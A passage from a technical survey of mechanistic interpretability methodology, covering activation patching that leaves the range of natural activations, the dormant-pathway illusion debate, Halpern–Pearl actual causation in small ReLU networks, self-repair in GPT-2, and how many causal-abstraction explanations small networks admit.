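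Grant and colleagues also measured the problem in language models for three intervention methods. One adds the average difference between two classes of activation, and another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns directions in activation space that carry a chosen concept and patches only the part of the activation along them. For each method, the researchers calculated the average distance they would have to move the altered activations to turn them into the natural ones. This distance was always larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

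Some researchers see nothing wrong with this. The network is a function that gives a definite output for every activation, and an intervention in Pearl's sense may set a variable to a value it would never take on its own. Some questions require such states. In the example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, A always equals X in ordinary runs, and forcing A to 1 while X was 0 exposed A's influence on the output.

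Researchers usually want to know how a network produces its ordinary behaviour, but an effect that appears only in an artificial state may come from computation that the network never performs on real prompts.

These positions concern different claims. "With v at 0, the output would be 2" is true whether or not any input produces that state, but it does not establish that the network uses v to process ordinary prompts. Grant and colleagues likewise hold that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

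The claim about ordinary prompts is also underspecified until someone defines "ordinary". A neuron that is inactive on a thousand sentences about Mary and John may be active on computer code. Whether *any* prompt up to a given length produces a certain state has a definite answer, because the number of such prompts is finite, but there are far too many to check. In practice, researchers compare a patched state with a sample of recorded ones.

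A divergence from that sample is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. Grant and colleagues contrast this with a small network that chooses class A if the total from its three ReLU units is positive, and class B otherwise. The third unit is inactive for all four natural activations, two from each class. Adding the average difference between the classes to either class B activation changes the decision to A, as intended. But in one of the two cases, only the third unit is active, and the network never uses that unit for a real member of class A.

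### The dormant pathway illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a search for a concept's direction can end up with a misleading result. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

- h₁ = x
- h₂ = 0
- h₃ = x
- output = 2h₂ + h₃

Suppose that x is 1 and a researcher wants to make the network behave as if x were 5. Replacing h₃ with 5 works, and so does patching along the direction that changes h₁ and h₂ by equal amounts. This patch sets h₁ + h₂ to 5, its value when x is 5, and leaves h₁ − h₂ at 1. The result is h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

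Yet h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ is 0 for every input. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ disconnected and h₂ dormant. The patch uses the information in h₁ to change h₂. Replacing both units completely with their values for the other input, 5 and 0, would leave the output at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. Part of the S-Inhibition heads' signal encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to search for a single direction that carries this information, once in the layer 8 MLP and once in the residual stream just after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

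The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation cannot affect anything later. The researchers split each direction into a disconnected part and a connected part. For the residual stream, the connected part was the part that the three Name Mover heads could use. The table gives the average reduction in the logit difference, where a 100% reduction would remove the preference for the correct name.

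| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |

When the disconnected part is removed, the effect remains in the residual stream but mostly disappears in the MLP, where patching the whole activation slightly improves the model's performance. The MLP direction had been tested on new names and sentence templates, so it was not merely fitted to the training examples. But the researchers could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect does not depend on anything the MLP had learned.

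Makelov and colleagues found the same thing with facts in GPT-2 XL. Some MLP directions made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the connected parts of those directions had no such effect on their own. They argue that this explains why an earlier method for editing facts worked even in layers that did not seem to store them. The edit can change the model's output by creating a new pathway, so its success does not show where the model stored the fact.

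### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about the geometry of activations, which interpretability methods should be able to discover. They also found that h₃, the direction in the small network that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine, fails the test. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

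That calculation uses the connected part at its reduced length. If the researcher scales it back to length 1, as the original code does, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction then passes too, because its connected part points the same way. Neither version of the test can distinguish the two directions in this network.

Makelov and colleagues had themselves called the labels in their small example artificial, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps the roles of the directions. They also considered whether the MLP in GPT-2 contains two signals that normally cancel out. They thought this unlikely, partly because of the random-weights result, but conceded that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true mechanistic explanation.

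The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues treat as a failure to find anything. They note that the logit difference can fall by half while the answer stays the same, as when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that consistently removes half of the difference matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The criticism of the experiment on facts seems stronger, because each direction was trained on a single pair of facts and only had to reproduce one known answer.

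Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar results. They could change the answer in 70% of cases by intervening on the residual stream and in 4% by intervening on the MLP, compared with 74.8% and 4.2% originally. Both groups conclude that the MLP has little to do with the position of the names. They disagree about whether finding an effective direction in the MLP counts as a discovery about the network, which depends on what the direction is supposed to explain.

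### Remedies, and a test with planted pathways

One remedy is to keep patched activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of natural activations with the same values of the relevant concepts. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence between patched and natural activations without reducing accuracy. On an artificial task, training only for closeness to natural activations lowered the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. Across 30 training runs, directions with less divergence also transferred better to classes left out of the search. But they warn that a smaller divergence does not guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

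Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether divergence is the right warning sign. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway was inactive on every test prompt and became active only if an intervention pushed a later layer beyond its usual state. By switching the pathways off, they could check whether a successful intervention still worked. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, one of which was choosing "he" or "she".

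On the pronoun task, false successes, which relied on a planted pathway, tended to lie closer to the natural activations than genuine ones did. In random pairs of one genuine and one false success, the false one was further away only 21% to 46% of the time, depending on the model and the type of pathway. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

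After the patch, their alternative test limits each later MLP neuron to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. When the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of their usual range, the test ranked false successes above genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, that figure fell to 39% to 70% in the three larger models. Checking combinations as well sometimes helped, but no version of the test was reliable in every case.

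Searches that use training are especially prone to finding such pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended on the pathways when these drove neurons out of range. In GPT-2 small, penalizing unusual activity in later layers cut this share from nearly all to under 5%. When the researchers prevented DAS from using the genuine directions, the penalty made it succeed less often, but at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on planted pathways.

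The results were more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range, and none of the patches that replaced a whole activation did. However, the same check had caught at most 2.6% of the false successes in which every planted neuron stayed within its range, so it provides only weak evidence about pathways of that kind. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task, where about 30% of DAS's successes depended on unusual activity when DAS could not use the most prominent directions. Liu and Chen call these successes candidates because nobody knows the correct answer for an unmodified model.

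### Claims that survive a change of baseline

A claim that names its comparison, such as "inserting this activation from that prompt lowers the score by 1.2", needs no support from other baselines, but a broader claim does. In the toy network with r = 1, "v pushes the output up" holds for every baseline because raising v always raises the output. The signs in the earlier table differ only because some replacements are smaller than the clean value of v and others are larger. The claim "v contributed 5" holds for only one baseline, and even "v contributed something" fails under mean ablation.

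An effect of zero may mean that the later layers don't use the component's output, or only that the replacement activation equals the original. Comparing the two activations distinguishes these cases. If the activations are the same, the experiment hasn't tested the component.

A researcher can check whether a result depends on the baseline by repeating the experiment with several kinds of comparison prompt and at least one other type of ablation, then reporting the range of results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for instance, repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation. If a component is important for only one kind of comparison, the claim should specify which kind.

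Varying the prompts will not expose every dormant pathway, since the MLP direction in GPT-2 still worked on new names and templates. Patching the whole component and removing the disconnected part of the direction are useful further checks, although the second check failed in the small network. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers send forward at a given position must pass through it.

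Many studies report how similar their patched activations are to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models state their confidence in an answer, found that its interventions stayed within natural variation in both direction and length. Liu and Chen's results suggest that this alone is weak evidence. The confidence study's better argument is that its interventions disturbed activations about equally at several token positions but had the reported effect at only one, which general disruption would not explain.

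A patch that passes all these checks can still have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their network of relu units with a third class and a number that represents the context. When this number is 0.7, the patched activation leads to class A, as intended. At 0.8 it leads to the third class, which the context could not have produced by itself at any value below 1. Testing more contexts makes it less likely that such an effect is missed, but a language model has too many possible contexts to test them all.

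## Which of several redundant components caused an output

Measured contributions come in degrees, but people also ask which component caused the output of a single run. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) separates general claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, from claims about actual causation, meaning what caused one particular event.

*From Type to Token* (2026) points out that the leading definition of actual causation presupposes the equations and circumstances of the case, and a researcher with a network has both. But a structural causal model does not by itself specify what counts as the cause of an event, as Strobel, Azeem and Leue note in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026). The researcher also has to choose a definition, and the available ones give conflicting answers even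 for networks with two hidden units.

### Two networks with a spare unit

Take two small networks, each with an input x, hidden units A and B that can be 0 or 1, and the output

y = relu(A + B) − relu(A + B − 1)

This output is 1 if at least one unit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The networks differ only in how they compute B:

- **OR network:** A = x and B = x
- **Backup network:** A = x and B = relu(x − A)

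When x is 1, the OR network is a case of overdetermination, because both units are on and either alone would produce the output. The backup network is a case of preemption, because A is on and keeps B off, but B comes on if a researcher silences A. Philosophers illustrate preemption with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters the bottle, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later if hers had missed.

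| Edit, with x = 1 | OR network: y | Backup network: y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B set to 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest definition of a cause is the but-for test used in law, under which A caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without A. Neither unit passes this test in either network, so the output seems to have no cause among the units that produced it.

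### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 to deal with such cases. They revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) describes it as the most influential definition of its kind, judging by citations, and lists several rivals. Under the 2015 version, a set of variables with their actual values is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

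1. The variables had those values, and the outcome happened.
2. Changing those values prevents the outcome, possibly while some other variables stay frozen at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Halpern calls the frozen variables, together with the change, a witness. This has nothing to do with a recanting witness.

In the backup network, setting A to 0 normally turns B on. But B was actually 0, so the definition allows us to hold B at 0 when we set A to 0, and y then drops to 0. A is therefore a cause. B's value of 0 is not a cause, because setting B to 1 leaves y at 1 whether or not we hold A fixed. This matches the common judgement that Suzy broke the bottle.

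Freezing B at its actual value does not help in the OR network, because that value is 1, which keeps y at 1 even if the other unit is changed. Only changing both units prevents the outcome, so the pair is the cause and each unit is only part of it.

The 2001 and 2005 versions also allow other variables to take values they did *not* have, provided that the suspected cause then passes a check that it is sufficient for the outcome. If we set B to 0, y changes with A, so A is a cause by itself. B is also a cause by itself, for the same reason.

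| Definition | OR network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither unit | neither unit |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | A, and also B | A |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | A and B together | A |

These definitions use the same equations and imply the same output for every run. They differ on whether a run with B switched off is relevant to a case in which B was on. No experiment can settle that, so "Did A cause the output?" is underspecified in the sense used here.

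Halpern sees arguments for both verdicts. It seems natural to call each unit a cause, but the older versions of the definition also do this for a network that needs *both* units, while the 2015 version distinguishes the two networks. He knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and settles for showing that a definition is useful.

Researchers usually test definitions of causation against people's intuitions about stories. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) cites experimental evidence that people's causal judgements differ even when they agree on the equations. *What caused what?* (2017) develops a rival account for systems such as neural networks and logic gates, and notes that people can also have contradictory intuitions about the same causal model when it is paired with different stories. Attention heads come with no story, so intuition is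 an even weaker guide for them.

Even under an agreed definition, whether A is a cause can depend on which values and variables we allow. If A may also take the value −1, then setting it to −1 in the OR network gives relu(0) − relu(−1) = 0, so A passes even the but-for test. The program for the OR network also computes an intermediate number, Q = relu(A + B − 1), which is 1 in the actual run. If we count Q as a variable, we can freeze it at 1 and set A to 0, and the output is relu(1) − 1 = 0. A is then a cause by itself under the 2015 version, although the program has not changed.

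Halpern gives a similar example about a forest fire and regards this dependence as a strength, because including a variable shows that the modeler is interested in *how* the outcome came about. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, likewise hold that a causal claim is true only relative to a model, so a disagreement about causes becomes a disagreement about which model is better.

### Causes that single-component tests miss

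Most searches for important components apply something like the but-for test to one component at a time. Mueller (2024) warned in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such searches systematically miss redundant causes. Suppose one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and either is enough to activate a third neuron that predicts country names. If the third neuron is near its maximum when both are active, removing just one of the first two changes little, and a researcher may conclude that neither matters.

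Mueller expected preemption to be easier to handle, because a researcher can find the main component, remove it, and see what takes over. This works only if the backup does not fully compensate. In the backup network, removing A does not change the output, so the researcher cannot find the main component this way.

One remedy is to use both directions of activation patching. With x = 0 as the comparison input, inserting the clean value of either unit into the comparison run of the OR network raises y from 0 to 1. In the backup network, inserting A's clean value also raises y, but inserting B's does not, because that value is 0. This direction of patching, called denoising, therefore identifies the same causes as the 2001 definition in both networks. Mueller also suggests injecting high activations into inactive components. Setting B to 1 in the backup network's comparison run raises y, but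 this shows only that B can raise y, not that it did so in the clean run.

Denoising has the opposite weakness. If an output needs two components at once, inserting only one has no effect. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore ran existing circuit-finding methods with both noising and denoising. They classified a connection as part of an OR gate if only denoising found it, as part of an AND gate if only noising found it, and as additive if both did.

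When GPT-2 small performed the indirect object task, removing one connection of an OR gate barely changed the output, but removing two changed it more. Most OR gates joined heads with the same function, which suggests these heads are interchangeable.

Redundancy also makes search results arbitrary. In the OR network, a search that tests A first will discard A and then keep B, while a search that tests B first will keep A. Chen and colleagues ran each method with 30 random seeds and compared the resulting circuits. For one method, with circuits of 1,000 connections, two circuits found by noising alone differed by an average of about 90 more connections than two found with both directions.

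In 2024, Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that effects in networks are usually additive. The OR gates in GPT-2 are evidence that such overdetermination occurs, but they don't prove that any two connections are exactly redundant. The classification depends on cut-offs for how many connections to keep, and in the backup network it would also label A's connection as part of an OR gate.

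### Dependence along a chain

Mueller also warns that when one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first may not count as a cause of the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the hiker survived because of the boulder.

A network can have the same structure. Let b be 1 if there is a boulder, let d = b represent ducking, and let survival be s = 1 − relu(b − d). With b = 1, setting d to 0 changes s from 1 to 0, so s depends on d. Changing b from 1 to 0 changes d, so d depends on b. But s is 1 for both values of b, because b also affects s directly and the two effects cancel.

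If one variable affects a second, and the second affects a third, the first may still not affect the third. Mueller cites a condition that rules this out: every path from the first variable to the third must pass through the second, and the first must be able to produce every value of the second. Individual heads and neurons will rarely satisfy this condition, because the residual stream carries information past them. The entire residual stream between two layers could satisfy the requirement about paths, but it is much harder to interpret. So if one experiment shows that head 1 affects head 2, and another shows that head 2 affects the answer, a researcher still has to test whether head 1 affects the answer.

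Keeping only components that affect the answer can also leave out what feeds into those components. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found a feature that helps continue numbered lists, but the study's circuit showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome. The new circuit contained features for particular numbers, which fed into features for lists of numbers, which in turn fed into features for increasing sequences. It also contained clutter, such as a feature that responds to numbers in citations.

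### Self-repair in language models

In self-repair, later parts of a network compensate for the removal of a component, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes removing a useful head improved the prediction.

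Part of this compensation, possibly 30%, did not come from any backup component. Before computing the scores, the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. The verdict depends partly on whether a researcher treats this measure as a variable that can be frozen, as with Q in the OR network.

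A 2026 experiment by Gong and colleagues closely resembles the Halpern–Pearl procedure. Removing the three Name Mover heads of GPT-2 small lowered the average logit difference on the indirect object task from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers also froze the eight known backup heads at their clean outputs, the difference fell by another 0.57, to about 1.7, which exposed an effect that the backups had masked. But at 1.7 the model still favors the correct name, so freezing these eight heads does not show that the Name Movers are an actual cause of the model choosing that name on an average sentence, though freezing a different set might.

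Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. Suppose a component adds 3 to a score, and a later neuron, which they call a counterweight, always subtracts two thirds of what the component adds. Removing the component lowers the score by only 1, which looks like repair, but the neuron has just stopped subtracting 2.

To test this, the researchers had four language models judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually changed these neurons' activations from their normal values to their values for the opposite statement. The contributions of later components changed roughly linearly, whereas a backup with a threshold would have done nothing until the signal was weak enough. Of 81 candidates, 52 behaved as counterweights and 16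 reinforced the signal. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

The main experiment covers only one task, and the researchers chose the candidates because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. The dispute is also partly about words. In the backup network, B equals 1 − A for any A between 0 and 1, a straight line with no threshold, yet B outputs zero in the clean run. The Halpern–Pearl definition depends on B's actual value and on what happens when B is frozen at that value, and the linear relationship determines neither.

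Self-repair is not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after the circuits for animacy (whether something is alive) were removed from four models, a second search found almost nothing to replace them, although it could have missed a backup spread over many connections. Self-repair can also change with training. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the compensation for one Name Mover head in GPT-2 grew steadily during further training on the task, until it changed abruptly.

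The method in *Slaying the Hydra* freezes some later heads at their original values, an idea taken from Halpern's witnesses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that freezing all eligible later heads gave worse circuits for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B on every measure. For Qwen3-1.7B, removing the resulting circuits had effects more specific to the task, but the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

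### Reporting the runs without naming a cause

One reply is that researchers should publish the results of every combination of edits and stop asking which component was "the" cause. The definitions of "cause" add no facts about the network, and readers could apply whichever one they prefer.

The table of ablations above is not enough to apply the 2015 definition, which gives different verdicts for the two networks even though their columns are identical. Readers also need the activations from the clean run, where B was 1 in the OR network and 0 in the backup network. Setting B to 0 therefore changes B in the OR network but keeps it at its clean-run value in the backup network.

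The number of combinations is a bigger problem. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) gives 2ⁿ as the number of runs needed for a complete causal account of n components, or about 2 × 10⁴³ for GPT-2 small's 144 heads. The Halpern–Pearl definition distinguishes three states for each component (changed, frozen or left to respond), so the same heads have 3¹⁴⁴, or about 5 × 10⁶⁸, combinations.

Better algorithms can skip many of these combinations. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that is guaranteed to find every cause under the 2015 definition and shows that it is practical for graphs of up to 15 variables. Strobel and colleagues handle up to 28 variables within three minutes per case, but their variables are yes-or-no features of a network's input, such as a loan applicant's income, not its internal components. For larger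 graphs, reporting only some of the combinations requires deciding beforehand what is relevant.

An engineer can decide which heads to remove without using the word "cause", but the word is harder to give up when somebody has to answer for an outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) discusses a woman who is refused a loan because of her gender, but whose credit score would have led to a refusal anyway. Changing either one alone does not get her the loan. However, the failed credit check never took place, and if that fact is held fixed, changing her gender does get her the loan. Under the 2015 definition, her gender is therefore a cause of the refusal and her credit score is not, a distinction that would matter to a court or an auditor.

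Even with an agreed definition of a cause, the answer may be a long list. Halpern discusses an election that a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. Under the older versions of the definition, each of the 17 voters is a cause. The result changes only if at least eight of them switch sides, so under the 2015 version each of the 24,310 possible groups of eight is a separate cause. The same counts would apply to a network in which 17 heads push toward an output and two equally strong heads push against it. Strobel and colleagues found more than one minimal cause in 68.7% of their cases. Woydt and colleagues note that scores which divide responsibility or blame require the complete set of minimal causes.

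A researcher who only needs to know whether one suspected component is a cause can often avoid this search, because one successful witness is enough under the 2015 definition. For A in the backup network, this requires the clean run and a second run with A set to 0 and B frozen at 0.

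## Choosing the units: edges, features and algorithms

In the OR network, A became a cause by itself once the intermediate number Q counted as a variable, although the program did not change. Path effects also depend on the list of variables, so before measuring one, a researcher has to decide which numbers in the network count as variables and which arrows connect them. To explain the network in terms of concepts or an algorithm, the researcher also has to decide which activations stand for which concept or step.

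### One function, several graphs

In the toy network, v is a copy of r, so a programmer can write the last line with both variables, with v alone or, as before, with r alone, and the output stays the same for every input:

| Last line of the program | Arrows into y | Effect of x through v | Output if x = 1 and v is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 2r + v + 3·relu(r + v − 1) | from r and v | 1 | 2 |
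| y = 3v + 3·relu(2v − 1) | from v only | 6 | 0 |
| y = 3r + 3·relu(2r − 1) | from r only | 0 | 6 |

The last column shows that one intervention on v distinguishes the three programs. A path's effect therefore depends on the program, and the function from inputs to outputs does not determine it.

Even when the program is fixed, the arrows in its causal model depend on which variables the researcher includes. Geiger and colleagues count one variable as a parent of another if changing the first can change the second while every other variable in the model stays the same. If the researcher leaves a variable out, arrows run directly from its parents to its children.

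Their example is a network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers:

- h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = relu(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = relu(x₁ + x₂)
- output = (h₁ + h₂ + h₃)/2

x₁ has no arrow to the output because it acts only through the hidden units. But if the researcher leaves out h₃, the last line becomes (h₁ + h₂ + x₁ + x₂)/2, and each input has a direct arrow to the output. Suppose x₂ is 2 and x₁ changes from 1 to 4. Holding h₁ and h₂ at their old values of 0 and 1 gives an output of 3.5 instead of 2, so the direct effect of x₁ is 1.5. With h₃ in the model, the same 1.5 is the effect of x₁ through h₃.

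Geiger and colleagues simplify further by replacing h₁ and h₂ with a single variable that records only whether x₁ is at least as large as x₂. The output is x₁ if the variable is "yes" and x₂ if it is "no", which is correct for every input. The direct effect of x₁ is now 0, because the output stays at 2 while the variable is held at "no". The new variable leaves out how far apart the two numbers are, so holding it fixed is a different edit from holding h₁ and h₂ fixed.

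### Witnesses that appear and disappear

The choice of variables also determines whether a graph contains a recanting witness. For the first version of the toy network, a researcher could use any of these lists:

| Variables | Recanting witness for the path through v |
|---|---|
| x, r, v, y | r |
| x, v, y | none, because only the input branches |
| x, two copies of r, v, y | none, because each copy has one outgoing arrow |
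| x, the pair (r, v), y | none, because the graph is a chain and contains no separate path through v |

Splitting the pair in the last row into r and v creates a witness, and splitting r into two copies removes it. The effect through v is 1 in each of the first three graphs because the edit to the program is the same. That effect can't be expressed in the fourth graph, which treats r and v as a single unit.

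In medicine, leaving out a variable can seem to make an effect identifiable. Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, describe a graph in which a witness makes a path's effect unidentifiable, while the effect seems calculable in a smaller graph without the witness. They object that this contradicts the intuition that more information is better.

In the two models from the proof by Avin and colleagues, Z affects R, and R affects Y both directly and through V. If a researcher leaves out R, its hidden disturbance U becomes a hidden common cause of V and Y, which the mediation formula does not allow. Applying the formula anyway gives an effect of −1/6 through V for both models, while the true effects are 1/6 and 0. The witness R is missing from the smaller graph, but the effect is still unidentifiable. In a network without random numbers, r has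 no disturbance, so leaving it out does not create a hidden common cause.

Gong and Zhu prefer to redefine a path's effect by giving the variables on the chosen path fresh, independent draws of their disturbances. Experiments can then identify the effect even when there is a recanting witness, but, as with recanting twins, it is no longer the effect within one individual.

### Two drawings of a transformer

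Each state of a transformer's residual stream, taken across all token positions, depends only on the state before it, so a researcher can draw the network as a chain with one node per layer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compresses a complicated causal model into a single chain in this way. Nothing bypasses a node in the chain, so replacing the entire stream after one layer transfers the whole effect of the input. Noising and denoising therefore agree, and the interaction is zero.

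In the other common drawing, each head and MLP is a node with a direct arrow to every later component and to the final scores. For GPT-2 small, this gives 11,611 arrows, or 32,491 if the researcher separates each head's query, key and value inputs, which determine where the head attends and what it copies.

Both drawings describe the same program exactly, but they suit different questions. "How much does this head affect the output directly?" makes sense only in the second, where "directly" means through no other head or MLP. The claim that every component has a bypass, and hence that a witness feeds it, is also about the second drawing. A researcher who wants to know which layer first contains a piece of information can use the chain and avoid both the bypasses and the interactions, but will learn nothing about individual heads.

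### Connections that the tests could not separate

After choosing the nodes of a circuit, a researcher still has to decide which connections between them belong to the explanation. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series of posts about explaining one tiny network, describes a case in which a set of tests settled which nodes to include but not which connections.

The network uses two hidden layers of two neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. *How far can observation take us* explains that each candidate circuit has a node mask, which lists the neurons it keeps, and an edge mask, which lists the active connections between them. According to *Poking and editing the circuits*, observing the circuits' behaviour from outside was not enough to choose between the two best node masks, numbers 34 and 44.

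The next tests treated a circuit as one large component and exchanged activations between a clean run and a comparison run:

- **Sufficiency:** the clean output returns when the circuit's clean activations go into the comparison run.
- **Necessity:** the clean output disappears when the circuit's comparison activations go into the clean run.
- **Completeness:** the clean output does not return when only the neurons outside the circuit get their clean activations.
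- **Independence:** the clean output survives when the neurons outside the circuit get their comparison activations.

Several circuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity, but circuit 34 alone scored highest on completeness and independence. All of its edge variants tied, even though in some pairs neither variant contained the other. The post suggests that tests on activations may have reached their limit, and that the next step is to study the weights.

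Full intervention access also allows editing one connection at a time, which would show what each connection does in the complete network. Whether this would select a single variant depends on what it means for a variant to omit a connection. If it means that the connection has no effect, an experiment can refute the variant. If it means only that the circuit can compute XOR without the connection, several variants may be correct at once.

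### Algorithms as explanations

Researchers often want to explain a network by an algorithm with a few meaningful steps. For example, the usual method for adding two-digit numbers is to add the ones digits, add the tens digits, and carry a 1 if the ones digits sum to more than 9. To claim that a network does this, a researcher needs to show that some part of its activations plays the role of the carry.

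Adding 38 + 45 = 83 needs a carry, and adding 21 + 16 = 37 does not. If we run the algorithm on the first problem but insert the carry from the second, the answer is 73. We then do the same in the network by taking the activations that supposedly represent the carry in the second run and copying them into the first. The explanation passes if the network also outputs 73.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such experiments in which the network and the algorithm agree. With n possible inputs, b as the problem being solved, s as the source of the inserted value, C as the carry and H as the activations that represent it, the formula is:

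IIA = (1/n²) · Σ over all b and s of 1[algorithm(b, C ← C(s)) = network(b, H ← H(s))]

The bracket counts 1 when the two outputs match and 0 when they don't. Researchers usually estimate this from a sample of pairs.

The theory behind the test is causal abstraction. Geiger and colleagues start with an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of network variables and a rule for translating the group's activations into a value for that variable. The groups cannot overlap, and some network variables may belong to none. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating its state always gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

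Abstraction requires more than matching outputs on every input. The chain x → v → y, which outputs 6 when v is 1 and 0 when v is 0, matches the original toy network on both inputs. But if the chain's v stands for the network's v, the chain is not an abstraction of the network, because setting v to 0 while x is 1 makes the network output 2 and the chain output 0.

Causal abstraction has stricter and looser forms. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when two models agree under all corresponding interventions, their agreement may not show where in the network a variable of the algorithm is represented. The alignment between the network and the algorithm specifies that location, but more than one alignment can exist.

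### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated how many explanations pass the usual tests. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

Their first network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons. They searched it in two ways:

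- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible circuit as if it were a network of its own and kept those that still computed XOR. For each, they looked for ways to label the neurons as logic gates that fitted the recorded activations. There were 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations.
- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps with an IIA of exactly 1. They found 159 such alignments, and both algorithms had some.

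The researchers then repeated the searches on many networks trained on different logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates, because in these experiments the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

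Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it had fewer spare neurons, but the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the complete network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

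These numbers combine different kinds of ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings of one circuit in another XOR network, and two comparisons from that list show why there are so many.

The first question concerns a neuron in the first hidden layer. Its activation is lowest when both inputs are 1, highest when both are 0, and in between when they differ. To label the activation 0 or 1, a researcher has to choose a threshold. With a threshold of −0.003, the neuron means "not both inputs are 1", and with a threshold of 0.321 it means "neither input is 1". The activations are the same under either threshold, so the question is underspecified.

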